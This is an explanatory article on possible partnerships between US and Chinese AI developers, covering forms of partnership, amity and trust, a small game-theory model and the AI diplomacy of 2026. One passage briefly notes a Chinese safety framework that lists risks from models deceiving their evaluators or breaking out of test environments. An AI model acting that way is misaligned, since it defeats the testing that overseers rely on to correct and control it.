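# Partnerships between US and Chinese AI developers: obstacles, amity and trust

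## What a partnership between US and Chinese AI developers would be

A partnership between US and Chinese AI developers is an arrangement in which companies or institutes that train advanced AI models, one in each country, agree to share research, technology, staff, computing power or ownership. It can range from two laboratories writing a paper together to one company buying the other. Firms have commercial reasons to want such arrangements, because each country has customers, engineers and models that firms in the other would like to reach. They also have a safety reason, because developers in both countries are building systems that nobody yet knows how to control reliably, and research on controlling them could be useful to all of them. The obstacles include export controls, investment rules and a good deal of suspicion between the two governments.

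### The developers

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists three US companies whose main business is models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and some larger technology firms that also train their own, chiefly Google, but also Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul sees Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies competing at the very top. China's field is wider, and its companies have more unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Meituan, which joined the race in June 2026, is a food-delivery company. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax also maintain models, and Gul puts the number of Chinese firms with competitive models in the dozens. An agreement could therefore cover most of the US frontier with only three companies, but any three Chinese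 companies would leave out most of China's field.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are probably more than half a year behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the top Chinese entry, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. It also reports that the lag could reach nine months, compared with an average of seven since 2023 by the research institute Epoch AI's count. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, saw a far smaller gap in October, but on a single benchmark. Chinese models have also tended to do better on tests with published questions than on private ones. A Norwegian researcher cited in Hindustan Times' *China is having another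 AI moment* measured a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

The two sides would also differ greatly in private funding. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures exclude state funding, which is large in China.

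### Alignment, and why it crosses borders

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their makers and users intend. It is needed because of how developers train models. They adjust a very large number of internal values, called parameters or "weights", until the model scores well on examples and tests, and a model can learn to score well in ways that nobody wanted. Alignment researchers devise better training methods, look for hidden failures before release, and build tools that monitor a system while it runs. Much of this work is the same whichever developer's model is being studied, which is why there is interest in joint alignment investment, meaning alignment research that two developers fund or staff together and whose results both may use.

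One developer's unsafe system can harm people in the other country because AI systems can act over the internet and be downloaded abroad. A system that operates computers for a user can reach a server in another country as easily as a local one. Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested one of these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and found that its safeguards let it help with building tools for cyberattacks. Stronger safeguards would not have removed the risk, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round them. Developers also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Britain's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, called the growing cyber skills of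 open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Both findings concern misuse, in which a person uses a model against a target. Alignment research is mainly about a different failure, in which a model acts against its own maker's wishes, but that failure would reach foreigners by the same routes. The danger also runs in both directions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing by the UK and US government institutes in July, placed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The most capable systems are American, so people in China have good reason to care whether those systems are safe.

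### Seven forms of partnership

The table sets out what two developers could do together, from the least commitment to the most.

| Form | What passes between the partners | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Knowledge, to anyone who reads it | The author can stop publishing but cannot take back what is out |
| Joint research | Unpublished knowledge, staff time, sometimes data and computing power | Either side |
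| Licensing | A right to use technology in one direction, usually money in the other | The owner, under the contract; the customer, by not renewing |
| Minority stake | Money for shares, some votes, often some inside information | The investor, by selling |
| Cross-shareholding | Shares and votes in both directions, perhaps no cash | Either side, by selling |
| Joint venture | Money, staff, technology and computing power from both; shared votes | Both together, or one side under the exit terms |
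| Acquisition | Money to the old owners, control of everything else to the buyer | The buyer, by reselling |

Publishing is barely a partnership, since the author does not know who the partner is, but it still transfers a great deal of knowledge and technology. Chinese developers have relied heavily on software and models that US companies gave away, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and Meta's LLaMA, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a policy brief from MERICS, a German institute for the study of China. In joint research, partners also share what people leave out of papers, such as failed experiments and the small tricks that make a training run work. Either side can leave a joint project and keep what it has learned.

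How easily an owner can end a licence depends on where the model runs. An owner that sells access to a model on its own servers can cut the customer off in an afternoon, but one that has handed over the weights has to go to court, possibly a foreign one. Hosted licensing already exists between the two countries. Microsoft, which runs data centres near Beijing and Shanghai, has been selling OpenAI's models in China, according to Business Times' *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* (2026). A third party can also end hosted access quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times reported, switched it off for everyone. In practice, governments can stop any form of partnership in the table except publishing that has already happened.

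A minority stake is a share in the ownership of a company that is too small to give control. The investor gets a claim on future profits and votes in proportion to its shares. It may also negotiate a board seat, which lets it see the company's plans. Ngor Luong, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a US congressional commission that AI companies buy into others to learn about their technology, to set up partnerships or to lock out a competitor. An investment can also improve the reputation of the company that receives it. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, gives the example of Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company whose profile rose because Intel's venture arm invested in it. A Chinese state-backed fund then invested as well.

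A shareholder can control a company with less than half its shares. A subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned electronics group holds 36% of Hikvision, a maker of surveillance and facial-recognition systems, and Luong treats that holding as one of the ways the state can influence a company. When the remaining shares are spread among many small owners, a block of that size can decide most votes. A minority stake in the strict sense, meaning one too small to give control, has to be well below 36% or come with limits on voting.

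In a cross-shareholding, two rivals each own part of the other, so each profits when its rival does. If the two stakes are worth the same, the companies can swap shares. The weakness is that either company can sell its stake. If one does, it no longer gains from its rival's success, while the rival still owns part of it.

A joint venture is a separate company, or a project under contract, that two firms own and run together. It is the hardest form of partnership to leave because both firms contribute resources and vote on how they are used. A firm that wants to leave needs a buyer for its share or the other firm's consent to wind up the venture, and someone must decide who keeps the technology. Good contracts address this at the start. An acquisition leaves only one party, so it isn't strictly a partnership, but it is included here because some cross-border deals have ended that way. For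 example, Meta bought Manus, a company with Chinese roots that makes AI agents, but the Chinese authorities had the purchase reversed.

The table ranks forms of partnership by commitment, not by how much useful knowledge changes hands. Ten engineers from each company working for a year on a shared problem could teach each other far more than either company would learn from owning 5% of the other's shares with no right to internal information. Somebody worried about secrets leaking should therefore look hardest at joint research and joint ventures. Somebody who wants to change what each company gains from beating the other should look at the forms that transfer shares.

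### Two hard cases

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that Cursor, a US company that sells a tool for programmers, built its own coding model on top of a Chinese open-weight model. Downloading a model doesn't require the firms to meet, share staff or hold shares in each other, and the Chinese developer cannot switch off the American product. This most resembles licensing, because weights come with terms of use, which vary. Epoch AI lists the weights of DeepSeek's R1 as unrestricted and those of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as open for restricted use. If the terms place no obligations on the user, using the model is more like using published research. The firms become partners when they have obligations to each other, for instance when the American firm pays for support or early access to the next version. Most use of Chinese models by US firms is therefore not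 a partnership, even if the firms come to depend on the models.

The other case is a Chinese citizen who works in a US laboratory. Staff and knowledge both seem to cross the border, but this is employment, because the contract is between a person and an employer and no Chinese developer is a party to it. The person may later leave, as Yao Shunyu did. Yao worked at OpenAI and by January 2026 was principal AI researcher at Tencent, according to the introduction to a Beijing panel in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Yao brought along any knowledge gained at OpenAI of how a frontier laboratory chooses its problems, and the two companies needed no agreement for this.

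Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country, so a laboratory may need a permit for a conversation between its own employees. A ban by nationality, like the one on Fable 5 in June, runs into the same problem because US laboratories employ so many people born abroad. *AI Keeps China, U.S. From Decoupling Despite Trade Tensions, Insiders Say* (Cheng, 2025) cites an investor at a technology conference who quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "Fifty percent or more of America's AI runs on Chinese brains". The remark is a slogan, and Huang has an interest in selling chips in both countries. It also does not separate Chinese citizens from Americans of Chinese descent. Even if the true share were half as large, it would still be a bigger tie between the two countries than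 any proposed joint venture.

### The ties that existed before 2022

Before October 2022, when the United States first put broad export controls on advanced chips for China, the two countries' AI industries had many links, and few people thought them remarkable. US technology companies ran research laboratories in China, the best known being Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, and American venture capital funds invested in Chinese start-ups. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, US investors took part in 17% of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. MERICS compares this with 3.7% for European investors between 2017 and 2022. US investors' share of the money may have been quite different, because an investor can take part in a deal by supplying only a small part of the funding. MERICS also notes that the Chinese industry ran mostly on domestic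 capital throughout. Chinese companies invested in the United States too, and Luong found that it was among the main destinations for foreign investment by Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and SenseTime.

Researchers had even closer ties. In roughly the five years before early 2024, about half of the English-language papers from leading Chinese technology companies had a foreign co-author. Luong warns that this figure overstates the ties, because it misses most work published only in Chinese and "foreign" includes Europeans and others as well as Americans.

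Corporate laboratories were the first of these ties to shrink. By about 2024, MERICS reported that US technology giants had cut back or halted their AI research in China. Microsoft's laboratory survived those cuts. *FAST 最佳论文得主、微软亚研刘璟，将入职犹他大学，正招募 PhD 和 RA*, a Chinese-language news item (张, 2026), reports that Liu Jing, a senior researcher there, announced a move to the University of Utah on 30 November 2026. The announcement shows that the laboratory still had senior staff, but not what its researchers may now work on.

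A 2023 presidential order set out to restrict US investment in Chinese AI, including venture capital, and Treasury rules now ban some deals and require notice of others. Luong expected Chinese start-ups to suffer from losing American expertise, contacts and endorsement as well as funds, which fits with foreign money having been a small share of total investment.

Joint research has held up better than either, at least outside the companies. Cheng reports a study in which Chinese institutions supplied 30% of team leaders in US–China scientific collaborations in 2010 and 45% in 2023. Those percentages don't measure how many joint projects there are. They also cover all of science, including fields like crop genetics, where a shared paper attracts less attention from either government than one on training a frontier model.

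## Amity, trust and verification as separate conditions

Scientists in the two countries kept working together while relations between their governments got worse, so good political relations can't be a strict requirement for cooperation. People who discuss AI partnerships often say that "trust" is missing, but they use the word for several things that need different remedies. Amity is how much one side values the other doing well, and enmity is how much it minds the other doing well. Trust is how likely one side thinks the other is to keep its part of an agreement. Verification means checking compliance without relying on the other side's word, so that evidence replaces part of the trust.

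An American and a Chinese developer might agree to test every new model for three months before releasing it. The American developer might be happy to see its partner prosper but doubt that it will wait the full three months. Or it might be sure that its partner will wait, yet hope the partner goes bankrupt. An outside inspector would help with the doubt but not with the ill will.

### Each without the others

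Friends can distrust each other because trust depends on more than goodwill. CREST's *A-Z of Trust*, a glossary from a British centre for security research, cites a 1995 theory that people judge trustworthiness mainly by ability, benevolence and integrity. A partner can be benevolent but lack ability. In 1950 Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in its atomic programme who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. American officials doubted that Britain could keep secrets, though they did not conclude that it wished them harm, and talks on sharing nuclear knowledge stalled. A friendly AI laboratory with poor computer security would be a bad partner for the same reason.

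Trust without amity is common in business, where firms rely on suppliers whose welfare they don't care about. It exists even in war, since an army that sends an officer across the lines under a white flag relies on its enemy to respect the flag.

Verification can work between parties with little amity or trust. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers while they still aimed missiles at each other. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, so neither had to rely on the other's own count. AI developers would find this harder to copy because a training run is a computation inside a building, which is harder to observe than a large, fixed silo.

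### Buzan's patterns of amity and enmity

The terms "amity" and "enmity" come from Barry Buzan, a scholar of international security who wanted to explain why certain groups of neighbouring states worry so much about each other. A common explanation was the balance of power, in which states change their alignments as others become stronger or weaker. Buzan added patterns of amity and enmity to this explanation. *A Mediterranean Region?* (Stivachtis, 2021) gives his definitions from 1991. Amity covers relationships from genuine friendship to an expectation of protection or support, and enmity covers relationships of suspicion and fear. Between them is a wide band of indifference, where feelings are too weak to matter or too mixed to be clearly friendly or hostile.

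Buzan thought that patterns of amity and enmity change more slowly than power does. They grow out of border disputes, ideology and long memories. In Stivachtis's example, the enmity between Greece and Turkey has lasted because it has become historical. Buzan and Wæver (2003) add in *Security complexes* that these patterns depend on how the actors interpret each other as well as on who is strong. If they are right, a change in which country leads in AI would not by itself make the US and Chinese governments friendlier or more hostile.

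Buzan's definitions mix wishes with expectations, since an expectation of support and a suspicion are both beliefs about what somebody will do. *Making Friends* (Thompson, 2015), a study of American friendships with Britain, Israel and Western Europe, comes closer to describing a pure preference, using Aristotle's idea of concern for another's welfare for its own sake. The study also suggests that amity and trust often go together because states interpret a friend's actions more kindly. In the 1950s Americans saw "communist imperialism" as a threat to global security but did not see the British Empire that way, because they already counted Britain as a friend. A Chinese developer would probably have to do more than a British one to earn the same trust from an American partner.

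Oskanian (2013), in *Amity and Enmity in Its Regional Context*, objects that Buzan's concept remained a "vague sketch" and that people who apply it tend to treat each state as a single agent. The second point is important for AI partnerships because engineers at two laboratories may wish each other well while their governments do not, and the companies' shareholders may be indifferent.

### What each condition does to an agreement

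A small game with hypothetical payoffs shows how the three conditions interact. Each developer either complies with the three-month testing rule or cheats by releasing early. The first number in each cell is the American developer's payoff and the second is the Chinese developer's.

| | Chinese developer complies | Chinese developer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **American developer complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
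| **American developer cheats** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability the American developer assigns to its partner complying. If the American developer complies, it can expect 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is 4*p*. If it cheats, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3. The same calculation applies to the Chinese developer. Neither wants to cheat a partner that complies, since 4 is more than 3, but each may cheat for fear that the other will.

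If an inspector quickly finds out when a developer has skipped its tests, the victim can stop waiting and release its own model, which raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Complying is then worth 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold falls to 1/2. If the inspector catches only half of the cheating, the victim's expected payoff is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.6.

Amity changes the payoffs. If each developer counts a quarter of the other's payoff as its own, mutual compliance is worth 4 + 1 = 5 and mutual cheating 2.5. A developer that cheats a compliant partner gets 3, and the partner gets a quarter of that, 0.75. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 0.75 + 4.25*p* is at least 2.5 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the probability that the other developer complies. The threshold for *p* is therefore about 0.47 without any inspector. Under enmity, each developer subtracts a quarter of the other's payoff instead.

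| Conditions | Trust needed before complying pays |
|---|---|
| No amity, no verification | 0.67 |
| Verification | 0.50 |
| Amity | 0.47 |
| Amity and verification | 0.30 |
| Enmity | 1.00 |
| Enmity and verification | 0.83 |

With this much enmity and no inspector, a developer would comply only if it were certain of its partner. If the enmity were any greater, it would never comply. Verification brings the trust required back down to a level that two enemies could conceivably reach.

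The results depend on the payoff for cheating a compliant partner. If that payoff were 5 instead of 3, a developer with no amity would do better by cheating, whatever it believed about the other developer. Trust would not help, and an agreement would need penalties large enough to change the payoffs.

### How a distrusted side can earn trust

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states below the threshold can get above it by sending costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. Two trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. Kydd applies the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who made large military concessions at the end of the Cold War, some without waiting for anything in return.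 A leader planning to expand would have had good reason not to make them.

A signal of trustworthiness is convincing only if sending it hurts a cheat more than an honest developer. Suppose that some developers are habitual cheats who would get 5 from deceiving a partner. Winning the other side's trust raises an honest developer's payoff from 2 to 4 and a cheat's from 2 to 5, so the cheat gains more. A fixed entry fee, such as a large payment into a joint safety fund, would therefore drive away honest developers before it drove away cheats. Letting inspectors into a data centre might work better, because an honest developer would lose some privacy, whereas a cheat would lose the chance to deceive its partner.

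*Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation, also finds cost an incomplete explanation, and argues that policymakers look at whether the leaders who send a signal have put their own political position at risk. Friendly statements do badly on both cost and political risk. Nordin and Smith (2018), in *Reintroducing friendship to international relations*, describe how Chinese officials and scholars have presented China as a new and friendlier kind of great power to calm fears about its rise. These officials and scholars may be sincere, but a hostile power would have reason to make the same statements.

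When trust is very low, even an honest side may be afraid to go first. It can start with something worth doing whatever the other side does. Gorbachev's release of the dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 exposed the Soviet Union to no military risk, but it impressed some of his American sceptics. Similarly, an AI developer could publish its own models' safety failures, because its customers may value the information even if no foreign rival reciprocates.

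### Five factors, and whether a US–Chinese pair has them

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. They worry that companies in a race will spend less on safety than they would all prefer, because each expects the others to cut back. They use a payoff table like the one above, with letters in place of numbers, and derive five factors from it that make cooperation more likely.

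| Factor | Meaning | Place in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side is confident that the other will cooperate | The probability *p* |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | The payoff of 4 |
| Low exposure | A side that cooperates alone loses little | The payoff of 0 |
| Low advantage | A side that cheats a cooperating partner gains little | The payoff of 3 |
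| Shared downside | Both do badly if both cheat | The payoff of 2 |

In the worked example, a one-point improvement in any of the four payoffs lowers the trust needed from 2/3 to 1/2. Partners who can't do much to increase trust can therefore work on whichever payoff is easiest to change. Amity is not listed separately because it acts through the payoffs. Some models of AI races include a number for enmity, which Askell and colleagues treat as making it worse to lose to a rival.

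A US–Chinese pair probably has a shared upside and downside, since alignment research and the harm from unsafe systems both cross borders. However, the developers' choices in the game depend on what they believe. If one of them thinks the danger is exaggerated, it will see mutual cheating as tolerable, and the downside won't be shared even if the danger is real. Askell and colleagues warn that such differences in perceived risk make cooperation harder, because the cautious company will expect the other to cut corners.

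What each partner risks depends on what they agree to do. Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worst between close competitors, so the American lead of more than half a year ought to help. A US developer could spend three months on testing and still be ahead of its Chinese partner, but it might fall behind other US developers, which are much closer and would not be bound by the agreement. A pact between one company in each country may therefore leave out the competitors that matter most. In joint research, the risk is that a developer cannot take back what it has taught its partner, and the developer that is ahead usually has more to lose.

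How much a developer would gain by cheating is uncertain. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage in being first, but they acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better, partly because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. If AI progress came in one sudden leap, being first could be worth a great deal. Companies would also have less reason to fear retaliation, since rivals might not get a later chance to retaliate. Developers who expect such a leap are often the most worried about safety, but they would also be the most tempted to break a safety agreement.

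US and Chinese developers most clearly lack trust, and American accusations that Chinese developers have trained models on US models' outputs have added to the distrust. Askell and colleagues point out that distrust reinforces itself, because a company that sees its partner losing confidence has reason to lose confidence too. They recommend opening up in small steps, so that neither side gains much by cheating at any one of them, and doing joint research, partly because it shows each company what the other is working on. But joint research takes some trust to start, so the first project would have to be one where a breach would do little harm.

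OpenAI's 2018 promise, which the paper quotes, shows how amity can affect a safety commitment. The company said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Somebody at OpenAI would have to decide whether a Chinese project was value-aligned, and that person's answer might depend as much on their feelings about China as on the project's safety record.

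### When governments can overrule the developers

The analysis so far assumes that the developers are free to keep their promises, but in practice they are not. The US government's ban on foreign use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and China's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus both overrode the companies' decisions. One could object that trust between firms is therefore worth little. Suppose the American developer is 90% sure that its partner wants to comply, but sees a 30% chance that the Chinese government will force it to break the agreement. The probability of compliance is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, just below the threshold of 2/3. Even complete confidence in the partner would raise it only to 0.70. The Chinese developer must make the same calculation about the US government.

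A natural way to enforce an agreement between developers is to make their governments parties to it. Askell and colleagues compare two American industry self-regulation schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. No regulator has authority over both American and Chinese developers, so each government would have to hold its own developer to the terms and promise the other government not to interfere. Askell and colleagues leave open what role governments should play when the companies are in different countries.

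Governments break agreements too. In 2015 the United States and Iran, though adversaries, concluded a nuclear deal together with China and other powers. Inspectors could check what Iran was doing but not whether the next US president would keep to the deal, and the Trump administration later withdrew from it. Global Policy's *Book Review* of *Trusting Enemies* calls the withdrawal a reminder to US adversaries that such agreements are at the mercy of American elections.

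A government that has signed an agreement is still less likely to overrule it than one that was never asked. If signing reduced the chance of interference from 30% to 10%, the probability of compliance in the example would rise to 0.81, well above the threshold. Getting the signatures would be the hard part, because there is more enmity between the two governments than between most of their engineers. Developers who can't wait for the signatures can start with work they would not regret having shared if either government ended the project.

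## What has damaged trust and what official talks have achieved

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They agreed to this during a dispute over whether Chinese companies had copied American models, and each suspected the other's motives for discussing safety. Most of the evidence on trust is public statements, which are weaker signals than actions that require a sacrifice, such as turning away customers.

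### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs far less than reaching the same ability independently. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

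American accusations became more serious during 2026. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that the memo did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns. Kratsios also warned that those who distill models deliberately remove safeguards, so a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

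On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns". This time the agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that China called the accusation "groundless". China has also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

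If the accusation is true, an American developer has some reason to doubt that the same firms would keep a safety agreement, but less than it might seem. A competitor wrote the terms of use, and a firm that breaks them loses little beyond an account, whereas a negotiated agreement would give the Chinese firm something it wanted to keep. It would be more worrying if a firm had disguised its identity to get access, since such a firm might also deceive an inspector.

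### Bans on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, and ABC News reports that both consider protecting the American lead a matter of national security. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the ban by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. OpenAI's restriction is looser in practice, because Microsoft has been selling OpenAI's models to customers in China.

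The bans probably reflect real concern, because they cost the companies revenue. That concern may be about distillation, Chinese military use or trouble with the US government, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Both companies have also called for cooperation with China on safety. Still, a joint venture with a Chinese firm would be awkward to explain for a company that won't sell such firms an ordinary subscription.

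The bans also affect safety research. Anthropic's terms bar safety teams at Chinese-owned developers from testing Anthropic's models, while American researchers can freely examine China's open-weight models.

### Why Beijing suspects that safety means containment

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Lim and Kok quote its claim that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". Amodei also wrote that controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation, and that the United States should meanwhile slow China's progress, partly by keeping US restrictions on chip sales. A reader in Beijing could take this as asking China to slow down too while staying behind the United States.

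China's Foreign Ministry replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the ministry was responding to how Amodei described China and took no position on any particular way of slowing development. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such proposals on both their safety benefits and their effect on competition.

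A defender of the essay could reply that a lead gives the cautious side time to slow down, which two evenly matched developers would not have. Chinese officials can't tell from the proposal whether that is the motive, because a government that only wanted to stay ahead would propose the same measures.

They were suspicious before the essay appeared. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. In July Xi Jinping said that AI must always be under human control, but objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Some other governments share the worry. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Pakistan warned at the UN Security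 Council in September against safety measures becoming "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is not neutral, since it is a founding member of the 29-country AI organisation that China launched in July.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | Who led it | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials of both governments | No agreement |
| Peru, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Statement on AI and nuclear weapons |
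| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Leaders discuss a dialogue but do not formalise it |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Vice-Premier He Lifeng | The US proposes a notification system for AI incidents |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | General pledge of more cooperation |

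The Geneva meeting followed a summit in California in November 2023, where Xi appeared serious about an emergency channel for AI. Four people who attended in Geneva told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "being a trap".

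Sullivan also thought the risk of losing control of AI seemed abstract to the Chinese delegation, because China was concentrating more on practical applications than on building systems that match humans at every intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts this. He thinks Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. The disagreement affects what American negotiators should do. Better evidence could change the delegation's position if it really found the danger remote, but if it was bargaining, it would want something in return, such as looser chip controls.

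Chinese concern seems to have grown since then. Zhao notes that version 3.0 of a safety framework from a Chinese standards committee lists risks from models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework is non-binding guidance. The research group Concordia AI, cited by The Korea Times, found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. An American negotiator raising these risks would now have less trouble being heard than in 2024.

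In Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. It was also an easy place to start, because neither government was likely to want a machine deciding on a nuclear launch and the statement included no way to check compliance.

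Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest until 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries with its ability to break into computer systems. Even so, shortly before the Beijing summit in May, almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, according to Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

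By September the Treasury was leading such talks. After meeting He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting mainly as trade consultations and reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part.

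The governments' accounts differ in small ways. China's commerce ministry counted the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), announcing the agreement in Washington, called the November meeting "the next round". The US administration described the November meeting as the first talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement kept the usual term.

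A larger difference was within the American side. Two days after the New York talks, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the White House meeting, he wrote that AI rules should stay exactly where they were. Roytburg concludes that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy did not fully match. This makes it harder for Chinese officials to judge whether the United States will keep an agreement, because the treasury secretary's promises may not bind the president.

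### What followed in October and November

On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Bessent, who gave more detail on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

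Xi and Trump were friendly at the Shenzhen summit, but relations between their governments were tense. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a rare airport welcome and a hug, and quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Friendship between the presidents can help start a dialogue, but it is a poor guide to what their departments will do, and Trump has only two years left in office.

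In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Without a written text, the two sides could later disagree about what they agreed to.

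Back in Washington, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, and also that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. This fairly describes both Trump's remarks and Amodei's essay.

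The governments then scheduled the next dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither appears to have published an outcome by 5 December. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### What the incident channel lacks

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An incident might mean a stolen model, a break-in by AI agents or a market crash. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have worked inconsistently even for events that were easy to define. When American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999,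 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

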